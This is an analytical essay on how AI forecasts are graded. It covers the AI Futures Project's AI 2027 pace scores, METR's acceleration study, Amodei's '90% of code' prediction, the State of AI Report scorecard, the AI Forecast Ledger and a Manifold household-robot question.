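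The method of combining the grades affected the overall score as much as any single grade did. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave 58% or 66%, depending on whether means or medians were used. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference comes largely from computing power, which accounts for seven of the predictions and was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to produce a mean of 75%.

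The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because it doesn't want nearly half the grade to depend on computing power, when most of its uncertainty is about what that power will achieve. That seems right for a question about AI's abilities. But the choice greatly affects the project's dates, which it adjusts using the pace. In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by each pace gives the following dates.

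| Pace | Where it comes from | Period starts | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lower average by category | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of the individual predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of the individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 results therefore put the start anywhere in an 11-month range. The forecasters then moved their headline dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

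In July 2026 they added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%. The fuller August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. It left out some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst, and late-2025 computing power, among the best. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the rise from 65% doesn't come from new evidence alone. In the same update they called public salience (how important people consider AI) their biggest miss, and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than their chosen survey showed. They may well be right, but if forecasters could drop any measure that disagreed with their impression, their forecasts could never be shown to be wrong.

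### Predictions in words

The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. These predictions had no resolution criteria, so the authors had to decide what each sentence had meant. For example, AI 2027 described coding agents taking instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The authors did not find much of this, but thought "the spirit of the prediction" was correct because people were giving agents more autonomy. A site that resolves questions by their exact wording would have marked the prediction wrong.

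They graded other predictions more strictly. They gave themselves little credit for predicting that companies would train models on a written specification of good behaviour, because companies were already doing so when the story came out. They conceded that the race was closer than they had expected, with the leading US company zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine. They did not decide whether "MechaHitler", an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, contradicted their prediction that extreme incidents of the 2023–2024 kind would stop. A footnote in the story had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and users had only partly provoked this episode.

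Readers spotted other gaps. One asked how a lead of zero to two months could be graded without naming the leading company. That reader took "frequently updated" models to mean weekly or even daily retraining, and would have given that prediction a B or B minus. But outside graders weren't always harsher. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, considered the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put reality only about a month behind them.

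The authors graded their own forecasts, which invites bias in their own favor, but they used the lower of the available averages as the headline and published a spreadsheet with every number. The bigger problem is that they left too many choices open until they knew the results: the starting values, the version of a graph, the rule for averaging and the meaning of words like "widespread". If they had published the formula with the story, anyone could have done the grading without having to trust them.

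### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

On 10 November 2026 the project shortened its forecasts. All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, published five days before. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It used an internal index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on this index, but since October 2025 they had been gaining about 29 a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR then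 guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

From this Lifland and colleagues derive an acceleration due to AI of 1.7 times. A simple way to reach that figure is to take 80% of the extra pace:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

With the most extreme of METR's alternative assumptions, the same calculation gives values from 1.08 to 2.52. At the low end, AI would hardly matter yet. At 1.7, reality is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, after being behind it for more than a year.

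The authors then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's judgement about experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads | Late 2027 |
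| Extending staff reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods counts for less because much of the evidence comes from one company. Anthropic's staff reported the speed-ups, its models rated how much of its research AI leads, and METR's study covers only Anthropic. If something unusual happened there in the past year, such as the release of a single very good model, several of the methods would extrapolate it into 2027. Each method also needs an assumption about where a SAR would fall on its scale. Even if Claude led all of Anthropic's research tasks under supervision, that wouldn't show that the company would choose Claude alone over the best human team.

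The forecasters changed their view a lot in response to one study. In August even the project's most aggressive model run, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Someone who fully believed that 4% should think the speed-up more likely than not only if METR's result were more than about 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it. The forecasters didn't trust their model that much, and they now think it was wrong, though they came to no firm conclusion about why. The other possible explanation is that METR's estimate is too high.

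Time horizon gives some support to that alternative. On a central path matching the speed of AI 2027, the 80% horizon should reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours in May. Reaching 120 hours would take about 5.3 more doublings, or 21 months at four months each, which would be early 2028. Horizons may have grown faster since May, so the gap may be much smaller. But on these figures, time horizon is behind the pace of AI 2027 while another proxy is ahead of it, and the November forecast follows that other proxy.

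Outsiders can't easily check which is right, because Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. METR had to withhold its evidence that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Without that evidence, readers can see that scores rose faster but not why, and the rise is evidence that AI is automating research only if the 80% share is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusions but complains about redactions in the most important part, METR's finding that nothing it observed would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, as METR reports it, is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do it.

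The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" but doesn't define "substantial". If Anthropic or OpenAI paused training for three months and no SAR arrived in 2027, its authors could reasonably say the condition wasn't met, and a critic could just as reasonably say the forecast was wrong. A question writer would have to specify how long a pause must last and how many companies must take part. They would also need a resolver with access to a company's internal evidence, and the public would probably have to take the resolver's word for it.

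## Grading predictions made without criteria: "90% of code" and "AGI 2027"

The AI Futures Project could compare its scenario with dates and numbers it had published in advance, but many predictions about AI are only a remark in an interview or a single line at the end of a report. Anyone who wants to grade one has to write the criteria afterwards, usually when the outcome is already known.

At a public event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (official transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

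Amodei was answering a question about jobs. He said a programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions, fit the program to other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to take over these tasks too, but gave no date for that.

"The code" could mean all the code in the world or only Anthropic's. It could include only lines that end up in a finished product, or also scripts that somebody runs once and deletes. "Writing" might cover a draft that a programmer then largely rewrites. The three months ended on 10 June 2025 and the six months on 10 September. He said "I think" without saying how sure he was. He also named no source of evidence, and there are no official statistics on who wrote the world's software.

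### Whose code, and which code

A little over six months later, the technology news site The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the figures for large companies were also low. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, puts the share of code written by AI at about 25% for Google in late 2024 and 30% for Microsoft by mid-2025.

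In October 2025 Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the reading most favourable to Amodei, that he meant his own company. Using public remarks and private conversations with employees, it estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning those added to a code base that other employees might use. On a minority of teams the share was about 90%. If all code that was at all useful counted, including scripts that ran only once, the share for the whole company was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

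The company-wide share kept rising. According to VibeCodeHQ, a site about AI coding, Anthropic's paper *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production code base in May 2026. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic said Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

| Reading of "90% of the code" | By 10 September 2025 | Since then |
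|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | False; perhaps 40% | No reliable count |
| Merged code across Anthropic | False; about 50% even a month later | True by September 2026 |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Probably true of a minority of teams | True |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Unclear, but above 50% | Very probably true |
| 90% of the work that programmers do | False | Nobody has measured it |

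AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, lists Amodei's 90% claim under 2025 and marks it missed. That grade is correct for the world's code and for Anthropic's code as a whole. The technology blog Daring Fireball expected the prediction to look laughable a year later, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concludes that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile", and that the 90% figure may well be true if one counts lines.

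By that time, AI was writing more than 90% of some programmers' code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months. But he is a very atypical programmer, so his example supports only a very narrow reading of the prediction.

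Amodei himself interpreted the prediction in different ways. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range in which only the top figure meets the prediction. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". His second answer narrowed a false claim to one that was probably true, but several journalists reported only the first.

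Other people's summaries also change what an estimate means. AI Productivity repeats Redwood's "closer to 90% than 50%" but describes it as the share of code in which AI was involved at all. Redwood had broadened which code counted, but had not loosened the standard for calling code AI-written.

### What 90% of the lines would amount to

A high share of lines doesn't require programmers to write less. VibeCodeHQ also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times the quarterly amount that had been usual there from 2021 to 2025. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining code would come to

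8 × 0.2 = 1.6

times the old quarterly output. These are rough figures for slightly different things, but they show that AI could write most of a company's code while its engineers wrote as much as ever. Amodei was therefore right to object, as he did in September 2025, when people treated the prediction as false because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers.

Writing 90% of the lines may also mean contributing much less than 90% of the value. METR roughly estimates that AI's code may be more than twice as long as a person's, and that some of it may be only 5% to 20% as valuable. If AI wrote 90 of 100 lines but needed exactly twice as many lines as a person, its contribution would be worth 45 human lines against the programmer's 10, or 82% of the total. If each of its lines were instead worth a tenth of a human line, it would contribute the equivalent of 9 lines against 10, or 47%.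 METR presents these differences in length and value as possibilities that Anthropic could check with internal data. METR adds that people may also have AI write code that contributes nothing to research because it is fun.

Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would become less than twice as productive. A reader objected that this could be true only if the quality of merged code had fallen a lot. The objection is reasonable because programmers are responsible for what they merge, but well-written code can still be relatively unimportant.

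### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm Air Street Capital, has graded its own predictions since 2018. Under its rules, each prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", usually about a year away. The next year's report grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. A partial prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company involved.

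The 2026 report graded ten predictions from 2025 and found two hits, five partials and three misses. It scores them at 20% counting only hits and 45% with half credit for partials. For all 69 predictions graded since 2018, the two figures are 48% and 57%.

Most of the five predictions graded partial had more than one part. One was that opposition to data centres would take the United States by storm and also sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition came, but the report appeared in October, before the November vote, so the graders could not yet judge the second part. They marked the prediction partial, though they could have left it open. Another was that Donald Trump would issue an executive order to ban state AI laws and the Supreme Court would then rule against it. Trump issued an order that targeted state laws through litigation and funding, and the graders found no matching ruling.

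Half credit changes what a bold prediction costs its author. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to widespread opposition and a 30% chance to opposition that also sways elections. If only a full hit counts, the two-part prediction should score 0.30 on average. With half credit for opposition alone, it should score

0.30 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.55.

The half credit is reasonable, because readers learned something from the part that came true. But a reader who sees only the 57% can't tell how much of it comes from predictions that failed one of their own stated conditions.

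State of AI Report's authors grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. Some of the hits also deserve suspicion. In 2021 they predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best score on the ImageNet test, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). *AI predictions for 2027*, which lists every verdict, cites as evidence a Google model that scored 89.53% with 475 million parameters, against 2.44 billion for the record holder. The model fell short of the target score and had about a fifth as many parameters, rather than a tenth, yet the prediction was graded a hit. Under the published rules, a prediction is a partial when a model approaches the threshold but doesn't cross it.

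Another prediction graded as a hit, about companies that acquire or build specialised chip firms, has a note that the 2024 report had "broadened" it. According to the rules, the authors never edit the original wording. Because they publish their reasons for the grades, anyone can find such cases and regrade them.

### "AGI 2027."

Some of the nine predictions in the 2026 report are demanding. One is that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led research on models when both have equal time and computing power. Someone would have to stage this contest within a year. It resembles the one between human and AI researchers that the AI Futures Project uses to define a superhuman AI researcher. The full text of the last prediction is "AGI 2027."

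"AGI 2027" has a year but no definition, threshold or evidence source. It also has no verb, so it could mean that AGI will exist by some time in 2027, that it will arrive during that year, or that people will say it has. Visitors to the site can vote on whether the prediction will come true, but their votes will be about different events. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains three of the nine predictions, but not this one.

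A grader in autumn 2027 could mark the "AGI 2027" prediction right or wrong for the same systems, depending on which of the many definitions of AGI they chose. By Forrester's criteria, AGI has already arrived, whereas most LEAP experts expect it to take decades before their panel agrees that it has.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus predicts that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, the opposite of Benaich's forecast. Unless they agree on a definition of AGI, both could claim to have been right.

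Even an unusual definition of AGI would make a forecast easier to grade. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, includes one by the programmer Victor Taelin, who offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as he could. Few people would call that AGI, but the forecast could be marked false without arguing over what the term meant.

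Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. The forecast requires abilities that at least match those of Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". "Most" still needs a number, but a system that was brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at biology, computer science and engineering would clearly fail.

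### The AI Forecast Ledger's case files

The AI Forecast Ledger grades other people's predictions, so it has to supply the criteria those people left out. Each entry gives a grading rule, archived copies of the evidence and a dated history of the verdict. Two language models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, also check verdicts blind. On 4 September 2026 the site listed 11 predictions, of which five had settled. Four were misses, and the one hit was a prediction of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

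One of the misses shows how much a prediction's grade depends on the rule used. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The Ledger counts this as met only if AI had displaced human radiologists by about 2021, through falling demand or headcount. The number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so the Ledger marks the prediction as missed.

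Hinton predicted how well a machine would perform, but the Ledger's rule is about employment, so it is a poor match for his forecast. AI Impacts told its survey respondents to keep the two apart. A grader could instead have asked whether any system in 2021 read scans better than radiologists did. Hinton's forecast would very likely still have failed, since reading one type of scan well is far from doing a radiologist's job, but it would have been graded on what he predicted. The Ledger's rule does have some basis, because Hinton also advised people to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer of them.

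Readers can see such choices in the dated history. In August 2026 the Ledger added a newer figure to the entry, a projected 25.7% growth in the supply of radiologists between 2023 and 2055. The site displays this figure as a measurement, but it is a forecast about years long after Hinton's deadline, and the verdict doesn't depend on it.

The list of predictions also changes. The AI Forecast Ledger's 15 August issue listed 12 predictions, including an open one that agents would earn revenue. Three weeks later, that prediction was missing. Its removal left the hit rate at one in five, because open predictions don't count, but removing open predictions can affect a site's future hit rate.

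### Early, late, right and wrong

Grading a forecast as "missed" doesn't show whether the event came a week after the deadline or never. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected, to show how far off they were and in which direction. Benjamin Todd is a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than there was, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only AI company leaders had mostly expected progress to be faster than it was, and not by much. When they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in "six to 18" months.

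Amodei's prediction fits that range if he meant merged code at Anthropic. AI's share of that code probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after he spoke. The Ledger can therefore count the forecast as a miss, and Todd can call it "only a little" too optimistic, without disagreeing about the facts.

Slow forecasts get very different grades under the two methods. A prediction that an event will happen by a certain date counts as a hit however early the event happens. Here are four forecasts graded both ways, each treated as a claim that the event would happen by the date given.

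| Forecast | Pass or fail | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months (merged code at Anthropic) | Miss | About 8 to 12 months late |
| Todd, on the LEAP panel: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Hit | At least a year early |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by about 2054 | Hit | About 28 years early |
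| State of AI Report, 2018: access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year | Miss | About three years late |

The researchers' forecast is the median from AI Impacts' fourth survey. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. If so, the forecast passes even though its timing is by far the worst of the four. Under pass-or-fail grading, claims like these can fail only by being too optimistic about the speed of AI. That helps explain why the Ledger's scorecard looks like a record of hype, while Todd finds that most people expected too little progress.

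Measuring forecast errors in months also allows comparisons between benchmarks. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, though Todd had thought of it as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%. For similar reasons, points on one test aren't comparable to points on another. The AI Futures Project's "pace of progress" measure for AI 2027 also allows comparisons between benchmarks.

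But grading forecasts by how late they are is too forgiving without a limit. If Amodei meant all the world's code, his forecast is at least 15 months late, and nobody can give a final figure until the event happens. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is sensible for a forecast ten years ahead, but it would excuse almost any error in a forecast of three to six months. The State of AI Report takes the strict view that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". People who must plan around a date need that rule, because a new law or a hiring decision can be useless if it comes two years too soon.

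Todd's range of six to 18 months is also hard to extend to longer forecasts. It could mean that events come up to a year late, or that they take up to three times as long as company leaders say. For a six-month forecast, both give a maximum of 18 months. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast powerful AI in about two years, so a one-year delay would move the date to early 2028, while tripling the wait would move it to about 2031.

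### Which predictions get graded

The hit rates of different lists are hard to compare. The Ledger has one hit in five, the State of AI Report has 48%, and Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, or 94%. The Ledger is meant to log the "loudest" predictions, which are often the boldest, and those with the earliest deadlines are settled first. Several of Marcus's predictions were that something would not happen, such as agents becoming reliable. The State of AI Report points out that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". That criticism is a little hard on Marcus, because many people in early 2025 expected reliable agents within the year and he disagreed.

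Todd's result also depends on which examples he chose. Many are benchmark scores and revenues, which rose very fast. He notes that forecasters were mostly right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes another set of forecasts, which people registered in advance for 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how important the public would consider AI, so "almost everyone underestimated it" would be a poor summary of that set.

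How a grader counts predictions affects an expert's score, even when everyone agrees on which predictions to grade. LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology*, from a Mexican university laboratory, describes grading 65 expert predictions about AI and law for 2025, which the team split into 141 separate claims. If an expert made five safe claims that came true and one risky claim that didn't, all in one paragraph, the expert would get five hits out of six if the team graded each claim, but a miss if it required all six to be true. Many of the claims were also so vague that they were almost impossible to get wrong.

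A grader also can't easily correct for difficulty by asking which predictions looked obvious at the time. In 2025, DeepLearning.AI's *The Year AI Went Industrial* said that the State of AI Report's new predictions mostly seemed like "matters of course", and gave as an example the prediction that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. The State of AI Report later graded that prediction a miss.

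A better correction is to compare forecasters on the same question. Redwood did this for Amodei, using an assumed probability because he hadn't given one. It took "three to six months" to mean about a 65% chance within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss. Redwood's author had expected a miss and estimated that he had earned a little over one bit of credit relative to Amodei. One bit means giving twice the probability to what happened, so he must have put the chance of a miss at slightly more than 70%. Even complete certainty would have earned only

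log₂(1 / 0.35) ≈ 1.5 bits.

One failed prediction made at 65% confidence is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster. It would take several such failures to show that Amodei's forecasts are generally too aggressive.

### What a grader owes the forecaster

Amodei never agreed to anyone's criteria, and he could reasonably object to some of them. A grader who required 90% of programmers to lose their jobs would be ignoring what he said in the next sentence. He could also object to having "essentially all of the code" marked as a failed prediction, because he said only that it "may" happen, which is a much weaker commitment than "I think we'll be there".

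Redwood handles this well. It specifies that it counts code of the kind employees sometimes write, probably measured by what they merge. It excludes text that AI generates as training data, but includes code that people would not have bothered to write without AI. It also gives results for other interpretations, so someone who prefers one of those can see the verdict.

Reading the prediction as a claim about Anthropic was not obviously charitable beforehand. A commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that building AI is more complex than most programming, so AI should write a smaller share of the code at Anthropic than in the rest of the world. The figures for Google and Microsoft suggest that Anthropic's share is higher, probably because its staff adopted their own product early.

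There should be limits to how charitably we read the prediction, however. Amodei was talking to a general audience about jobs across the economy, and most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general. If he meant Anthropic's code, he could easily have said so. The fairest grade is false on the natural reading and about 8 to 12 months late on a generous one. His later claim that the prediction was "absolutely true" deserves more criticism than the original error, because by then he could have looked up the number.

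Harsh grading can also discourage specific predictions. Redwood worried that its own post would have this effect on company leaders, and promised to praise those who made such predictions. Amodei's remark was specific enough to be shown wrong within six months, which makes it more useful than most of what executives say about AI.

Graders could avoid much of the trouble by writing criteria as soon as someone makes a prediction and asking the forecaster to correct them. The Ledger can do this for open predictions, because it displays its rules before the outcome is known. Its entry on Hinton, however, dates from June 2026, about five years after his deadline.

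Benaich can still publish a definition beside the "AGI 2027" prediction, preferably before the next big model release. The State of AI Report's rule against editing a prediction allows this. If he doesn't, it won't be fair to grade the prediction as either a hit or a miss in 2027. Metaculus would annul the question, but the State of AI Report has no such grade.

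## The Manifold question on a general household robot

Matthew Barnett, who wrote Metaculus' long, adversarial Turing test question, also wrote Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. Unlike "AGI 2027", which had no criteria, this question has 16 lettered conditions in four groups and also requires evidence from real homes. One robot anywhere in the world is enough, but it has to meet the conditions before 1 January 2030.

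| Clause | What it requires | What it blocks | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied homes | Works autonomously in a variety of homes, with pets, doorways, several levels, different floors and fragile objects | A robot trained for one show kitchen | How many homes |
| Chores | At least five of six "complete" chores: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plants and pets | A machine with a single trick, such as a robot vacuum | Whether a chore is complete without every task listed under it |
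| Adapting to users | Learns routines, follows specific instructions, responds to spoken and unspoken cues | A robot that repeats a fixed program | How much adapting is enough |
| Quality and speed | Results at least as good as most people's, within 500% of the average human time | Slow or careless work | Whether the limit is five or six times as long |
| Failures | A person has to step in on no more than 5% of chores | A robot that constantly needs rescuing | Whether the 5% applies to each chore or to the average |
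| Evidence | Independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies from real homes, with satisfied users | An edited demonstration | Whether the robot must be on sale |
| Discretion | Barnett decides, possibly after consulting experts | A robot that fits the wording but clearly can't run a home | How he would decide a close case |

### Stairs and remote control

The requirement for several homes addresses a common weakness of robot videos. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that most demonstrations show a robot fine-tuned for a specific task and setting, and that viewers shouldn't assume it could work elsewhere.

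Traders disputed "multi-level spaces" more than any other part of this clause. One doubted that manufacturers would put much effort into stairs and wanted the question to resolve YES if a robot met every condition except that one. Others replied that a robot stuck on one floor is less practical, and that the rest of the criteria point to a very high bar. One of them expected stairs to be much easier than washing dishes. The text better supports the strict reading, because stairs appear in a list of things the robot must have demonstrated.

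In an early comment on Manifold, another trader imagined a set of robot arms that a person wheels into the kitchen or laundry room and switches on. The arms would sort and clean whatever was within reach. The trader would have called this a revolution in household robotics, but it wouldn't meet the question's criteria because it can't move around by itself. The question might therefore stay open even if the robot did most of a family's housework.

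The word "autonomously" should exclude a robot that a person controls remotely. One example is 1X's NEO, which was on sale for $20,000 in October 2026 but worked under an operator in a VR headset, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). One trader objected that a remote-controlled robot is hardly autonomous, and another replied that it could learn a chore from an operator and then do it alone. A robot trained that way should qualify, because the criteria don't cover how a robot learns. Occasional help is harder to classify. If a robot hands control to an operator whenever it sees a wine glass, the operator prevents the error and there may be no failure to count, but the robot isn't fully autonomous.

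Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* avoids this problem by allowing no human "in the loop". When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, the question's author ruled it out as mostly remote-controlled. The question also requires an advertised price for private households and a robot that can do five of 15 listed tasks "out of the box". But the question sets no limit on failures, so a robot that failed at half the meals it cooked might still count as able to cook.

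### Must laundry include ironing?

Barnett lists "sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing, and putting away clothes" under laundry. The word "including" introduces that list, while "such as" introduces the tasks under cleaning, cooking and pet care, which suggests that those tasks are examples. The robot also has to do *complete* chores. Read literally, this wording means that a robot that can't iron doesn't count as able to do laundry.

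This has a limited effect, because a robot needs only five of the six chores and can skip laundry. A robot that skips laundry has to cook, wash dishes, clean, look after plants and care for pets. If ironing is optional, a robot that does the rest of the laundry can skip cooking instead. So the outcome for a robot that can do everything except iron and cook depends on how Barnett reads one word.

Traders argued about ironing in autumn 2025, after the robotics company Figure released a video of its Figure 03 robot. One wrote that the robot now had almost all the required skills. Another asked whether anyone would trust it with an iron. The first trader replied that ironing was the only laundry task missing, and that the robot could do the others "to some degree", though not yet well enough to satisfy users. The second trader thought a polished video gave little idea of whether the robot could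 do any of them reliably in a real home.

The sceptic was right about the evidence. Another trader pointed out that Figure could have arranged the rooms, trained the robot for those exact tasks and filmed many takes. A video of a robot folding a shirt once doesn't show how often the robot drops one.

### Five times as long, or six

If people take an average of 30 minutes to clean a kitchen, 500% of that time is 150 minutes. Somebody who reads the limit as "up to 500% longer" would allow 180 minutes.

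Another of Barnett's questions, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, helps to settle what 500% means. This Metaculus question, which Manifold also hosts, requires a robot to prepare meals within 130% of the time a professional cook would take and at a speed "comparable to a real human cook". A comparable speed is consistent with taking 1.3 times as long but not 2.3 times, so by analogy 500% should mean five times.

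The difference could decide the outcome, because Epoch AI found that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. Epoch also argued that a household robot could be five times slower without losing its value if it worked while its owner was out. That is true of vacuuming but less so of cooking dinner, since a meal that takes a person 40 minutes could take the robot three hours and 20 minutes and still be within the limit.

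### What the 5% limit demands

A chore consists of many steps, and a single mistake can ruin it. Suppose a chore has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the robot has the same chance p of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the robot completes the chore with probability p¹⁰. To reach 95%, it needs

p = 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.995,

or about one failure in 200 steps. A robot that succeeds at 99% of its steps completes only 90% of its chores, and one that succeeds at 95% completes 60%. Longer chores are harder still. If unloading a dishwasher means putting away 40 items without a mistake, the robot has to get each item right 99.87% of the time.

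The limit is easier to meet because Barnett counts only errors that need a person to fix them, so dropping a sock and picking it up again doesn't count. A robot that makes a mistake on 5% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes can still complete 95% of ten-step chores, because only 0.5% of steps end in an uncorrected mistake. Retrying takes time, but the time limit is generous enough to allow it.

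Failures may also happen together. If a dirty camera spoils every step of one chore in 20 and nothing else ever goes wrong, the robot meets the limit while succeeding at only 95% of its steps. The formula is therefore a guide to how dependable a robot has to be when its mistakes are unrelated.

If a robot at the 5% limit did five chores a day, somebody would still have to intervene almost twice a week (35 × 0.05 = 1.75). That is probably tolerable for laundry but not for a pan on a hot stove, which may be why Barnett added a condition about recognising fire risks and electrical hazards.

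The words "on average" could let a robot pass even if it often fails at one chore. A robot that failed 1% of the time at cleaning, laundry, dishwashing and plant care but 20% of the time at cooking would have an average failure rate of 4.8% across the five chores, so it would pass if Barnett averaged them. Applying the limit to each chore separately would fit the question's aim better.

The 5% limit on failures doesn't cover all breakages. An error counts as a failure only if it leaves the chore unfinished to even a minimum standard, so a robot that breaks a glass every evening but cleans the rest of the dishes hasn't failed. The criteria also require a low rate of damage, but they don't give a number. The limit also excludes breakdowns between chores, so a robot that needed a technician every month could stay within it. One trader thought these breakdowns would be the real obstacle, because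 grease in the air, dirty sensors and worn cables disable robots long before software becomes the problem. Another thought software was the only bottleneck, since a robot with a human operator could already do nearly all the tasks. That is a good reason to think the hardware can perform the movements, but not that it will last for years in a kitchen.

Checking the 5% limit on failures takes more evidence than most product reviews contain. A robot that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 chores in a row, so a reviewer who watched 20 successes could easily overrate it. A robot that fails 5% of the time has just under a 5% chance of completing 59 chores in a row. An evaluator who wanted reasonable confidence that the rate was below the limit would therefore need about 59 runs without a failure, or nearly 300 to test five chores separately. One family could supply these in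 two months by having the robot do all five chores daily, though a single home wouldn't satisfy the clause on variety.

### Satisfied users and the price of a robot

Barnett's evidence clause would be stronger without the word "testimonials". A company can collect a hundred testimonials and publish the best five, and the word "independent" may apply only to reviews. The clause does require evidence from real homes, which excludes the Figure 03 video.

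It also led to a dispute over price. One trader suggested that the robot should cost no more than hiring people for five years. Others objected that the description had no price limit and that people had already placed bets on that basis. One of them said that nobody changes a market's criteria after betting has begun "unless a clarification of ambiguity is needed".

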